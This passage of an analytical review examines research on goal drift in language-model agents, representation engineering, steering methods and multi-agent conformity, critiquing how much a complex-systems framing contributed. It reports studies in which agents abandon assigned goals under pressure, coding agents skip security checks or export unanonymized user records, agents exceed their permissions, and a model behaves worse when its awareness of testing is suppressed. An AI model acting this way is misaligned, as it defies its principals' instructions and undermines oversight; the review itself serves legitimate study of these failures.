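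The result also has a simpler explanation than Gall's law: it is easier not to learn a habit than to unlearn it. An experiment would tell us more about the framing if the two explanations predicted different outcomes. In his essay, Steinhardt advised developers to pretrain models mainly on prediction and instruction following, and to leave tool use and contact with the outside world to fine-tuning, because a model that acts on the world early is more likely to develop goals about it. The difficulty of unlearning gives no particular reason to expect that, so researchers could test the framing by training two models on the same tool-use data, one early and one late, and comparing how often each pursues goals about the outside world that nobody gave it.

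## Measuring goal drift in AI agents

If there is a path from the law that systems develop goals of their own to an experiment, it has two steps. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues described how an AI system's goals might change, and in 2025 a different group built a test, citing that description.

### Intrinsification

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and colleagues call their discussion of goal drift the most speculative part of their work. The main mechanism they propose is intrinsification, in which an agent comes to want for its own sake something it first wanted only as a means. For example, people want money because it buys things, but many go on wanting more when there is nothing they plan to buy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the brain learns to associate money with the pleasures it pays for, until money alone triggers the reward. Reinforcement learning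 also strengthens behavior that earned a reward, so an AI agent might come to seek the conditions that usually accompanied its successes. If gaining power was one of those conditions, the agent might end up seeking power in general.

This argument is an analogy with human psychology, and it would be just as plausible to someone who had never heard of complex systems. Hendrycks and colleagues use complex-systems reasoning only at the end, when they imagine a society that has handed many decisions to AI agents. They write that those agents would form a complex system. The agents might create feedback loops by imitating one another, and competition might favor agents with certain goals. The complex-systems framing therefore contributed to the argument about groups of agents but very little to the argument about a single agent, which is the one researchers went on to test.

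Hendrycks and colleagues also stated that goals can drift if agents keep adapting after training. The experiments below used models whose weights stayed fixed, so the models could adapt only to their context. A model's context is the text it takes into account when it acts, including its instructions, incoming messages and the record of its actions so far.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave three reasons for measuring goal drift. First, agents already do long jobs without supervision, and a coding agent told to edit certain files might gradually start editing others. The second reason was intrinsification, for which they cited the 2023 overview. Third, they wanted to know how long a model can keep any goal, because a deceptive model would need that ability to carry out a hidden plan.

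In their simulation, a language model manages the portfolio of a fictional firm called Apex Capital. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, assigns it a goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the model receives new prices and buys and sells stocks. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so money spent on one goal is not available for the other. The researchers could therefore read drift from the purchases and did not have to trust the model's account of its motives. They used four settings:

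- In the baseline, the agent starts with no holdings and nobody pressures it.
- Under adversarial pressure, it receives emails and news articles over 30 quarters that argue for the competing goal, though they never order it to switch. Once it strays, it also receives articles that praise the new strategy.
- In goal switching, the agent first pursues the other goal as a means. For example, it maximizes profit until the fund manages $5 billion, and then it must notice that it has reached the target and go back to cutting emissions.
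- The last setting combines goal switching with pressure.

The drift score is *φ*_b − *φ*_e, or zero if that is negative, where *φ*_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal in the baseline, and *φ*_e is the same share in the evaluation. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure in the evaluation scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the score over 20 pairs of runs. For goal switching, they added an inaction score, which measures how much of the final portfolio is still in stocks the agent should have sold, compared with the baseline.

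Subtracting the baseline is a good design choice, because an agent that always invests badly does not count as drifting. Replacing negative scores with zero slightly raises the average score. If the share of right investments were equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the baseline, the average score would be 0.05 without any drift. This effect is far too small to explain what the researchers found.

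Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt merely stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. The more capable models did worse on the profit goal, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scoring above 0.9 and the two smaller models between 0.5 and 0.6. The agents gave up profit more readily than emissions, although the human example of intrinsification might suggest that they would hold on to profit. The researchers could not tell whether the models preferred the environmental goal or the messages in its favor were more persuasive. They noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to what developers train models to be, for instance by arguing that the agent could help pension funds.

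Drift fell significantly for every model and both goals when a stronger prompt told the agent that the assigned goal was its only one and that it should completely ignore the other. Very little drift remained when the agent faced pressure alone.

In goal switching, the strong prompt did not prevent drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing the temporary goal for just 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even though the temporary phase exceeded 90,000 tokens in some of them. Its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old holdings. The other models were also more likely to keep old holdings than to buy new ones that contradicted their goal.

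### Imitation as the likely cause

Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents failed to switch back because the instructions had become too distant in the text. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. With one exception, the drift scores were much lower than before, so distance alone does not explain much of the failure.

Arike and colleagues also replaced everything the agent had done in the temporary phase with meaningless sentences, while keeping the messages it had received. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies in the record, as one would expect if the agents were imitating them. The agents that showed this effect most strongly also tended to have drifted most in the original test, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

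This result makes intrinsification a less likely explanation for the agent's failure in the trading task. The meaningless replies had never helped the agent achieve any goal, so it had no reason to start valuing them, yet it failed in much the same way. An agent that keeps buying profitable stocks because its record is full of such purchases may not value profit for its own sake. To test intrinsification as the 2023 overview describes it, researchers would have to train an agent by reinforcement learning in a setting where the means and the end always occur together, then separate them and observe which one it pursues.

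In a further experiment, two models each continued the other's record. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks when continuing its own record, but it bought some when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, but another group soon followed up on the idea.

### Newer models and inherited drift

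*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 families on the trading task. When the assigned goal was profit, all these newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

Those near-zero scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.51 to 0.93, because Menon and colleagues used an even more explicit prompt than Arike's strong one and scored drift differently. They compared the money in right and wrong stocks at each moment without subtracting a baseline, so a portfolio with 60% in the right stocks and 40% in the wrong ones scores 0.4. But GPT-4o mini still drifted under the new prompt and scoring, so the improvement in newer models is real, at least in this task.

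Then Menon and colleagues gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. When the record contained a 32-step goal-switching phase, GPT-5.1 was the only model that reliably recovered within ten steps. Most of the others spent new money correctly but did not sell what they had inherited.

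All the models in the pressure test continued the same recorded run, so the results may depend on peculiarities of that run. A different test suggests the problem is wider. Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, so a model can also be misled by its own record. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

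Models that put the system prompt above other messages were not consistently better at resisting drift. The researchers tested this by having a user message directly contradict the system prompt. The GPT-5 models, which resisted drift, always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it was among the models that drifted most easily. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, although they had switched goals without trouble when the system prompt changed.

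Menon and colleagues also built an emergency-room task, in which the agent is instructed to order a queue of patients with the insured first. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critical patients put pressure on it to treat the most severe cases first. The score is the share of possible ordering mistakes that the agent makes. Most newer models again resisted the pressure, but the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Inherited drift was weaker than in the trading task, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over a record made under pressure. The researchers thought sorting a queue might leave less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

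Many people would prefer an agent that drifted in this task, because it would treat the sickest patients first. The score measures departure from instructions, which may or may not be harmful. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers have no agreed criterion for separating goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives, and that the proposed measures are still early and not standardized.

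The same six researchers got a less reassuring result with coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming jobs in random order and a rule that favored one value over another. One rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. Comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini, which had kept to its goal in the trading task, broke this rule in no runs at the start and in every run by the ninth job. It showed no such rise when the rule required security and the comments argued for speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke rules without pressure but gave way when comments appealed to privacy, or to security over convenience. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy and exported user records without anonymizing them.

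The jobs came in random order, so the rise can't be due to harder jobs coming later. The codebases were small, and the researchers designed the rules to force a choice between two options. Still, the result limits what one can conclude from the trading task, because a newer model may keep to a goal that its training gives it no reason to reject but abandon one that conflicts with its training.

### Several failures under one name

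Other studies from 2026 describe failures that neither imitation nor trained values would explain. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the text the model later works from. In "binding drift", the text contains both the goal and the objects it concerns, but the model no longer matches them correctly.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) demonstrates one way an agent can lose a goal. Software that runs agents on long jobs periodically summarizes their history to save space, and the summary may omit rules that the agent had obeyed while they were in its context. The resulting increase in violations was 8.3 times larger for an organization's own policies than for hard safety norms. Exempting the rules from summarization, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero in the main test, though Chen also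 reports cases where this fails.

An agent can also hold on to requirements that the user has withdrawn. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied dialogues in which users revise their requests and found that the old requirements still affected the final answer. The average task score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information in the dialogues increased. A program that kept an explicit list of current requirements recovered some of the loss.

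OpenAI found a similar problem in its own models. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), as quoted by LessWrong user generichousewife b, reports that they retained instructions less well on long runs and improved after training for that ability.

### Does drift settle down?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent's drift from its goal settles at a stable level, rather than growing the longer the agent runs, as it should if small errors accumulate. The paper borrows from dynamical systems theory and control theory, which Ammann had named among the methods of the better complex-systems work. Of the drift studies here, it comes closest to using complex-systems tools.

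At each turn *t* of a conversation, Dongre and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next tokens with those that GPT-4.1 gave. The difference, *D*ₜ, is zero when the two models agree exactly. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next with the equation

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise.

If *b* is negative, a large difference tends to shrink at the next turn. The expected change is zero when *D* = −*a*/*b*, which is the estimated equilibrium. For the model LLaMA-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the equilibrium was about 20.4. When the researchers reminded the model of its instructions during the conversation, the estimate fell to 17.6.

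Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift with reminders, but their estimate for the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. In their equation, each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + *b*, so the process settles only if *b* lies between −2 and 0. But the fitted *b* for the smaller model with reminders was −2.44, which would make the differences swing back and forth by ever larger amounts. The most likely reason for this value is too little data, since the conversations in their controlled writing task lasted only eight turns.

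A more basic difficulty is that *b* can be negative without any force pulling the model back. If *D*ₜ is just random noise around a fixed level, an unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one. In that case *b* would be −1, and the equation would account for half of the variance in the changes. Without reminders, the fits for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B gave *b* = −0.96 and *b* = −1.05, and each accounted for 49% of the variance. These numbers are what a constant gap plus noise would produce. A constant gap between two models may not be drift, because different models word their answers differently even in the first turn.

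The simpler observation, that the differences did not keep growing over these short conversations, does hold up. The reminders also seem useful whether or not the equation is right. In simulated customer-service dialogues, they reduced the average difference by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of the responses rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

A fairer test of the equilibrium idea would compare it with rival models. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) does this for groups of agents, fitting several classical models of opinion change to the same data and selecting among them.

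Much longer runs show occasional breakdowns rather than a steady decline or a stable level. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop of bad decisions in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's context was. Vending-Bench tests whether a model can keep a business going, which is not quite the same as keeping to a goal. Still, averaging over such runs would hide the failures that matter most.

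Some drift is more consistent. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents exceed their permissions for a task, and repeats each task four times. For the three models that exceeded their permissions most often, if a task led to a violation in one run, it led to one in about 83% to 86% of the repeats. Something about those tasks, not just chance, must have produced the violations.

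### How much the maxim predicted

On a generous reading, the systems law means that an agent will eventually act on goals other than the one it received. Arike and colleagues' results are consistent with that, but almost any score above zero would be. The law gave no reason to expect a score of 0.9 rather than 0.3, or to expect that two or three sentences in a prompt would remove most of the drift. It attributes new goals to how the system is organized, whereas the best evidence for the trading task suggests that they come from imitating the record. The law also did not predict that newer models would resist pressure that older ones gave in to. Someone who also believed that large systems behave in new and less manageable ways might have predicted the opposite.

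Research on language models did better. Arike and colleagues took the imitation hypothesis from earlier experiments in which models changed their behavior after seeing many examples of the new behavior in their context. The hypothesis implies that more examples should produce more drift, and that it shouldn't matter much which model produced them. It led Menon and colleagues to design their test of inherited drift, and they could reuse the trading simulation because Arike's group had published the code. This is the kind of ratchet Habryka had asked for, but it came from ordinary machine learning experiments. The same is true of the attempt in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) to train a supervising agent that detects and corrects drift during a task.

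The framing deserves some credit for the experiments, because Arike and colleagues built the goal-switching setting to look for early signs of intrinsification. But they took the idea of intrinsification from the psychological part of the 2023 overview. The part that uses complex-systems reasoning came closer to a correct prediction. It suggested that agents might imitate each other and create feedback loops, and inherited drift is a case of one model imitating another. But the suggestion did not specify which models would imitate others or under what conditions, and Menon and colleagues do not cite it. They also tested only a single handover from one model to the next. A feedback loop would require the drift to persist or grow over a series of handovers, which researchers could test with the same simulation.

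## Representation engineering

The idea behind the goal-drift experiments came mostly from psychology, whereas representation engineering owes more to complex systems, at least in how its proponents justify it. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), whose last author was Hendrycks, named the approach. It proposed that researchers look for the patterns of activations (the numbers a model computes while processing an input) that represent a concept such as honesty, and work with those patterns directly instead of first tracing the neurons or circuits behind them.

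### The argument against mechanisms

Zou and colleagues started from a distinction between two views in neuroscience, which David Barack and John Krakauer had described in 2021. The first view explains cognition by connections between individual neurons, and the second by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues thought the first view had explained simple mechanisms well but had worked less well for more complex phenomena. They placed mechanistic interpretability with the first view and their own approach with the second, and they connected this choice to complex systems through Anderson's "More Is Different".

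"Representation Engineering" makes its bluntest case against mechanistic explanation in an appendix section headed "Mechanisms are flawed for understanding complex systems." According to the appendix, researchers who reduce a system to its mechanisms may miss emergent phenomena, and changing a mechanism often has diffuse, unexpected effects on the rest of the system, which is why safety engineers commonly work from the top down. The main text adds some evidence from neural networks. Finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work, and some networks keep functioning when researchers remove entire layers, which is hard to explain if each behavior depends on a particular chain of connections.

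The point about understanding does not fully support the heading. A behavior that no single part shows may still follow from the parts and their connections, and a circuit describes connections. Zou and colleagues accept that representations can in principle be derived from interactions among neurons, as human psychology can from neurotransmitters, but they write that this is not necessarily a useful way to study them. They say representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability, "just as biology is not applied chemistry". They also concede that bottom-up research is needed, and they hope that people will build "staircases" between the two levels. Hendrycks made the case against mechanisms again in a 2025 essay with Laura Hiscott.

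Researchers can test the remaining claim, about the method's usefulness, by comparing it with rival methods. The point about control is more awkward for Zou and colleagues, because adding a vector to a model's activations also changes a complex system from within. By their own reasoning, this should have diffuse and unexpected effects.

### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

The basic method has five steps:

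1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in the concept of interest. For honesty, both prompts contain the same statement, but one tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be dishonest.
2. Run the model on both and record its activations at a chosen layer. The activations at one token form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a vector *h*.
3. Subtract one activation vector in each pair from the other, and find the direction *v* along which these differences vary most. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
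4. To read the concept in a new text, compute the dot product *h* · *v*. This is the projection of *h* onto *v* if *v* has length one.
5. To control the model, replace *h* with *h* + *αv* while it runs. The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* suppresses the concept.

Zou and colleagues call the first three steps linear artificial tomography, or LAT, by analogy with a brain scan. They found that between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. The procedure finds the direction without labels. They did use a few labeled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true", because a principal component has no built-in sign.

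Suppose a model had only two activations per token. On question A, they are (5, 4) when the prompt asks for honesty and (1, 1) when it asks for a lie. On question B, they are (6, 1) and (2, −2). The difference is (4, 3) both times, and dividing it by its length of 5 gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). The honest activations have readings of 6.4 and 5.4, and the dishonest ones have 1.4 and 0.4, so a threshold of 3.4 separates them. The questions also differ in subject, but this shifts the honest and dishonest activations for a question by the same amount, so subtracting within each pair cancels the shift.

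A new activation, *h* = (3, 0), has a reading of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.4, which is on the dishonest side. Setting *α* = 2 changes the activation to (4.6, 1.2) and raises its reading to 4.4.

The same example shows how steering can cause side effects. If the direction (1, 0) stands for formality, steering toward honesty has also raised formality from 3 to 4.6. The size of such a side effect is *α* times the dot product of the two directions, so it is zero only when they are perpendicular. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes a common hypothesis that language models pack so many concepts into their activations that the directions can't all be perpendicular.

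A fixed vector also shifts the model's activations the same way for every input, whether or not the input needs it. Zou and colleagues therefore tried two refinements. The first, a contrast vector, is the difference between the model's activations on the current input under the two prompts. It fits that input, but using it more than triples the computation needed to run the model. The second, LoRRA, trains a small set of additional weights so that the model's own activations match the shifted ones. It adds almost no computation once training is over.

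### Truthfulness and honesty

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version that Zou and colleagues used, the model must pick the one true answer from several options. The standard way to score this takes the option whose words the model finds most probable. Zou and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. In one, they asked the model to describe in words how true each answer was. In the other, they read a truthfulness direction from its activations, and they repeated this with three different sets of examples for finding the direction. The percentages of correct answers for three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat were:

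| How the answer is chosen | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable wording | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Model's verbal rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| Reading *v*, three example sets | 55.0 to 58.9 | 49.6 to 54.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |

The three sets of examples came from different sources and gave similar results, which is good evidence that the direction is not an accident of one dataset. The improvement over the standard score is very large, but asking the model for a verbal rating also achieves much of it. For the middle model, the verbal rating did about as well as reading the activations, and for the largest model it achieved roughly three quarters of the gain. The truthfulness direction worked far better than the verbal rating only for the smallest model.

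The experiment shows that the activations contain information about truth that the standard score does not use. Zou and colleagues went further and concluded that the low standard scores were largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the models knew the truth and gave a different answer. The data do not establish this. Common misconceptions appear often in text, so a model may assign a high probability to a false sentence without being disposed to assert it.

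They then steered two of the models and scored them in the standard way. A version of activation addition, an existing method that also adds a vector to the activations, raised the 13-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 38.8%. A fixed reading vector raised it to 42.4%, LoRRA to 47.5% and contrast vectors to 54.0%. For the smaller model, the fixed vector scored only 0.4 points higher than activation addition, so most of the improvement came from the refinements rather than the vector itself. Prompting the models to be truthful did not improve the standard score, so steering did better than the simplest alternative on this test. Contrast vectors still depend on prompts, though. For each question, they amplify the difference between the model's activations when it is told to answer truthfully and when it is told to answer untruthfully.

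Zou and colleagues found a direction for honesty by telling a model to be honest or dishonest about true statements. This direction distinguished the two cases in new examples more than 90% of the time. They built a lie detector by summing the readings over 20 middle layers, and tried it on a story in which a student has secretly thrown away a gradebook and must report a grade of D−. The detector responded more strongly when the model lied about the grade. But it also responded to the words "say that I did better" in an answer where the model mentioned the temptation to lie and then told the truth. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. These detectors seem to track the topic of lying or violence as well as the act, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the immorality detector may not reliably track intent. They demonstrated the lie detector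 on a handful of stories and left a full evaluation to later research.

The experiment on memorized text has better controls. A 13-billion-parameter model completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a vector for memorization cut this to 37.9%, while a shuffled version of the same vector left it at 87.4%. The model's accuracy on a related ability, recalling the dates of historical events, fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. The effects were smaller in text-based games that offer chances to seize power or act immorally. LoRRA lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's power score from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, and the model earned almost the same reward as before.

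### Hazardous knowledge, circuit breakers and utilities

Three later projects from Hendrycks's group built on this work to different degrees. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also introduced a way to remove such knowledge by training the model so that its activations on hazardous texts move toward a random direction while its activations on ordinary texts stay close to what they were. Scores on the biology and cyber questions fell most of the way to the level of random guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. Other researchers later recovered much of the lost knowledge, so the training seems to have hidden it more than removed it.

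The random direction shows that the method doesn't need to find a representation of hazard, though it does need texts that someone has already classified as hazardous. It uses representation engineering's idea of training on activations instead of outputs, but draws much less on the claim that concepts have representations worth studying at their own level.

Circuit breakers (2024) are closer to the original 2023 paper, in which Zou and colleagues found a direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, even when an attack had made the model comply. Under one automated attack, a 13-billion-parameter model refused only 16% of harmful requests. When they amplified the model's internal representation of harmfulness, it refused 83%, while the share of ordinary requests it followed fell from 98% to 92%. Circuit breakers make a related change permanent by training the model so that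 activations that would lead to harmful output no longer resemble their original form, while preserving the activations in ordinary conversation. The first evaluations reported large gains in robustness, including against kinds of attack not used in training. Later tests with other attacks obtained harmful output from the protected models much more often, so the original figures overstated how general the protection was.

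*Utility Engineering* (2025) is about what models prefer. Mazeika, Hendrycks and their colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a score to each outcome, with some uncertainty. If outcome *x* has mean score *μ*ₓ and variance *σ*ₓ², the probability that a model prefers it to *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model whose choices were random or circular would fit this badly. Larger models fitted it better than smaller ones, and probes could read the scores from their activations.

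This result could have come out differently, and it fits a weaker form of Gall's law about goals, in which coherent preferences appear gradually as models grow. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the statistical model in the 1920s to analyze human judgments, so the complex-systems framing contributed the question more than the method. It is also unclear how much these preferences affect behavior, since an AI model that must choose between two outcomes in a questionnaire may never act on that choice.

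### What existed before 2023

The paper's own account of earlier work makes it hard to credit the framing with the central idea. Zou and colleagues cite work from 2013 showing that arithmetic on word vectors can capture meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The paper also cites linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers were using by 2017 to predict properties of the input from a network's activations. In 2022, Burns and colleagues found directions for truth in language models without labels, by requiring consistent answers for a statement and its negation.

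Control had precedents too. Turner and colleagues developed activation addition in a series of blog posts and a 2023 paper, and Zou and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline. Also in 2023, Li and colleagues edited activations to make a model's answers more truthful. Turner's and Li's groups were working on the same problem at about the same time, and both reached the step *h* + *αv* without arguing that mechanisms are the wrong unit for complex systems, which is strong evidence that the complex-systems framing was not necessary.

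Zou and colleagues combined reading and control in one program, applied it to about a dozen safety topics, and introduced contrast vectors and LoRRA. They also recommended four kinds of experiment for checking a direction: whether it correlates with the concept, whether adding it changes behavior, whether removing it impairs the behavior, and whether restoring it brings the behavior back. The last two resemble lesion studies in neuroscience and rescue experiments in genetics. None of this uses a model or theorem from complex-systems research. The framing probably contributed to the choice of research topics, by encouraging them to attempt many high-level concepts without waiting for circuits to be understood, but it didn't contribute to the technique.

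The top-down argument implied that people could find useful representations of high-level concepts without knowing the circuits. This turned out to be right for many concepts, but it was not a very risky prediction by 2023, because anyone familiar with probes and word vectors would have made it too.

### AxBench and the simpler baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the most important comparison with simpler methods in *AxBench*. They generated 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Then they tested methods on two tasks with two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

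In the detection task, a method must judge whether a passage contains the concept. Its score is the probability that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering task, the model must follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and it is zero if any rating is zero. This prevents a method from doing well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly.

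| Method | How it works | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells a model what to look for or include | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| LAT | Takes the main direction of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
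| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Trains a classifier on how often each word occurs | 0.914 | not tested |

LAT did poorly at both detecting concepts and steering. A classifier that only counts words detected concepts far better. Subtracting two averages, which is simpler than finding a principal component, beat LAT at both tasks. Sparse autoencoders, a tool from the biology-style program, were slightly better than LAT at steering, but both were far worse than prompting.

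The test put LAT at a disadvantage in two ways. First, Wu and colleagues paired its examples at random, whereas Zou and colleagues had found that LAT works better when the two examples in a pair are alike except for the concept. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, about half of all random pairs contain two of the same kind, and their difference carries no information about the concept. Second, many of the concepts were words or topics, which a prompt can easily request, whereas a deceptive model may ignore a request for honesty. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. They found that better-labeled features made sparse autoencoders nearly competitive with one form of fine-tuning, but still not with prompting.

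The 2023 paper had already given reason to expect this ranking. When Zou and colleagues compared ways of finding a direction for utility (how desirable a situation is), the difference in means did best overall. A trained linear classifier detected utility most accurately, but its direction barely changed the model's behavior. AxBench shows the same split on a much larger scale, with the probe near the top at detection and near the bottom at steering. The model may hardly use a direction that predicts a concept well.

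### How reliable steering is

Average scores can also hide failures on individual inputs. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition, a variant that averages the differences between matched pairs, on two chat models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes their results. The effect varied greatly between inputs, and on a significant share of them the vector pushed the model the opposite way. This was partly because the models were biased toward certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples were balanced. The same behaviors tended to be hard to steer in both models, so the problem lies more in the data or the behavior than in a particular network. Vectors also generalized best where they were least needed, in cases where the model already showed the desired behavior without steering.

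Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured the side effects implied by the argument about diffuse effects. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models. For each method, they recorded how strongly the target concept appeared and how much eleven other measures worsened, including fluency, mathematics, general knowledge, bias and truthfulness. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage on average.

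In the smaller model, prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the rating for relevance to the instruction by 0.11. A-PSR, a recent method that trains steering to mimic a prompt, raised the concept rating by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. The difference in means raised the concept rating by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. Methods that compute a direction without training it, such as LAT, generally had the worst tradeoffs. Yang and colleagues used matched pairs of examples, which should have suited LAT better than AxBench's data, but LAT still raised the combined score in English by less than 0.1, the minimum gain for inclusion in their comparison across languages. Most of the methods in that comparison reduced relevance and fluency more in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English.

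The warning about diffuse effects was correct, but it applies to interventions on representations as well as mechanisms. Prompting, which leaves the model's internals unchanged, had the best tradeoff in this comparison. Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering, because its strength is adjustable and it can push a concept further than a prompt does. Weak steering occasionally improved other measures. Their models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and the gap between prompting and steering may be different in the largest systems. In AxBench, the gap was wider for the larger model, mainly because that model followed prompts better.

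Progress on the tools has been steadier. *RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) converted 337 public datasets into examples for 94 concepts and behaviors, so researchers need not write their own each time. On 817 TruthfulQA questions, vectors made from this general data kept 78% of the effect that contrastive activation addition had with its original, purpose-built data. For detecting refusals, the two kinds of data worked almost equally well. This is the kind of ratchet Habryka wanted, because one group can now check another's method on shared data.

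AI companies have found uses for both halves of the method, mostly where prompting would not work. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic described suppressing internal representations connected with the model's awareness that it was being tested, to see whether it would behave worse, and in some cases it did. Prompting is less suitable for this because telling a model that it is not being tested may make it suspect that it is. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes work that informed the probes Google uses to catch misuse of its models. Existing probes had failed when inputs were much longer than their training examples, so the researchers designed new ones. These are classifiers trained on labeled data, a technique that comes from older research on probing and would have been available without the complex-systems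 framing.

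## Predicting the behavior of groups of language models

Ammann had named the dynamics of many interacting language models as a direction for complex-systems research. The topic suits that framing well because each part of the system is a complete model, so a researcher can test one model alone, test the group, and see whether the first result predicts the second.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, made this comparison using a theory of magnetism. They claim that a group of agents can settle on the opposite of its usual position, and that two measured numbers predict when this can happen.

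### Fifty agents and two opinions

In their simulation, 50 agents run on the same language model, and each holds one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the other 49 with their opinions, and asks it to choose which opinion to support. The answer replaces the agent's old opinion. Agents remember nothing from earlier steps, and the prompt gives no arguments and no reward for agreeing. The program also renames the agents and reshuffles the list every time, so no agent can build up a reputation.

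The collective opinion, *m*, is the number of agents that support A minus the number that support B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if all agents support A, 0 if they are evenly split and −1 if all support B.

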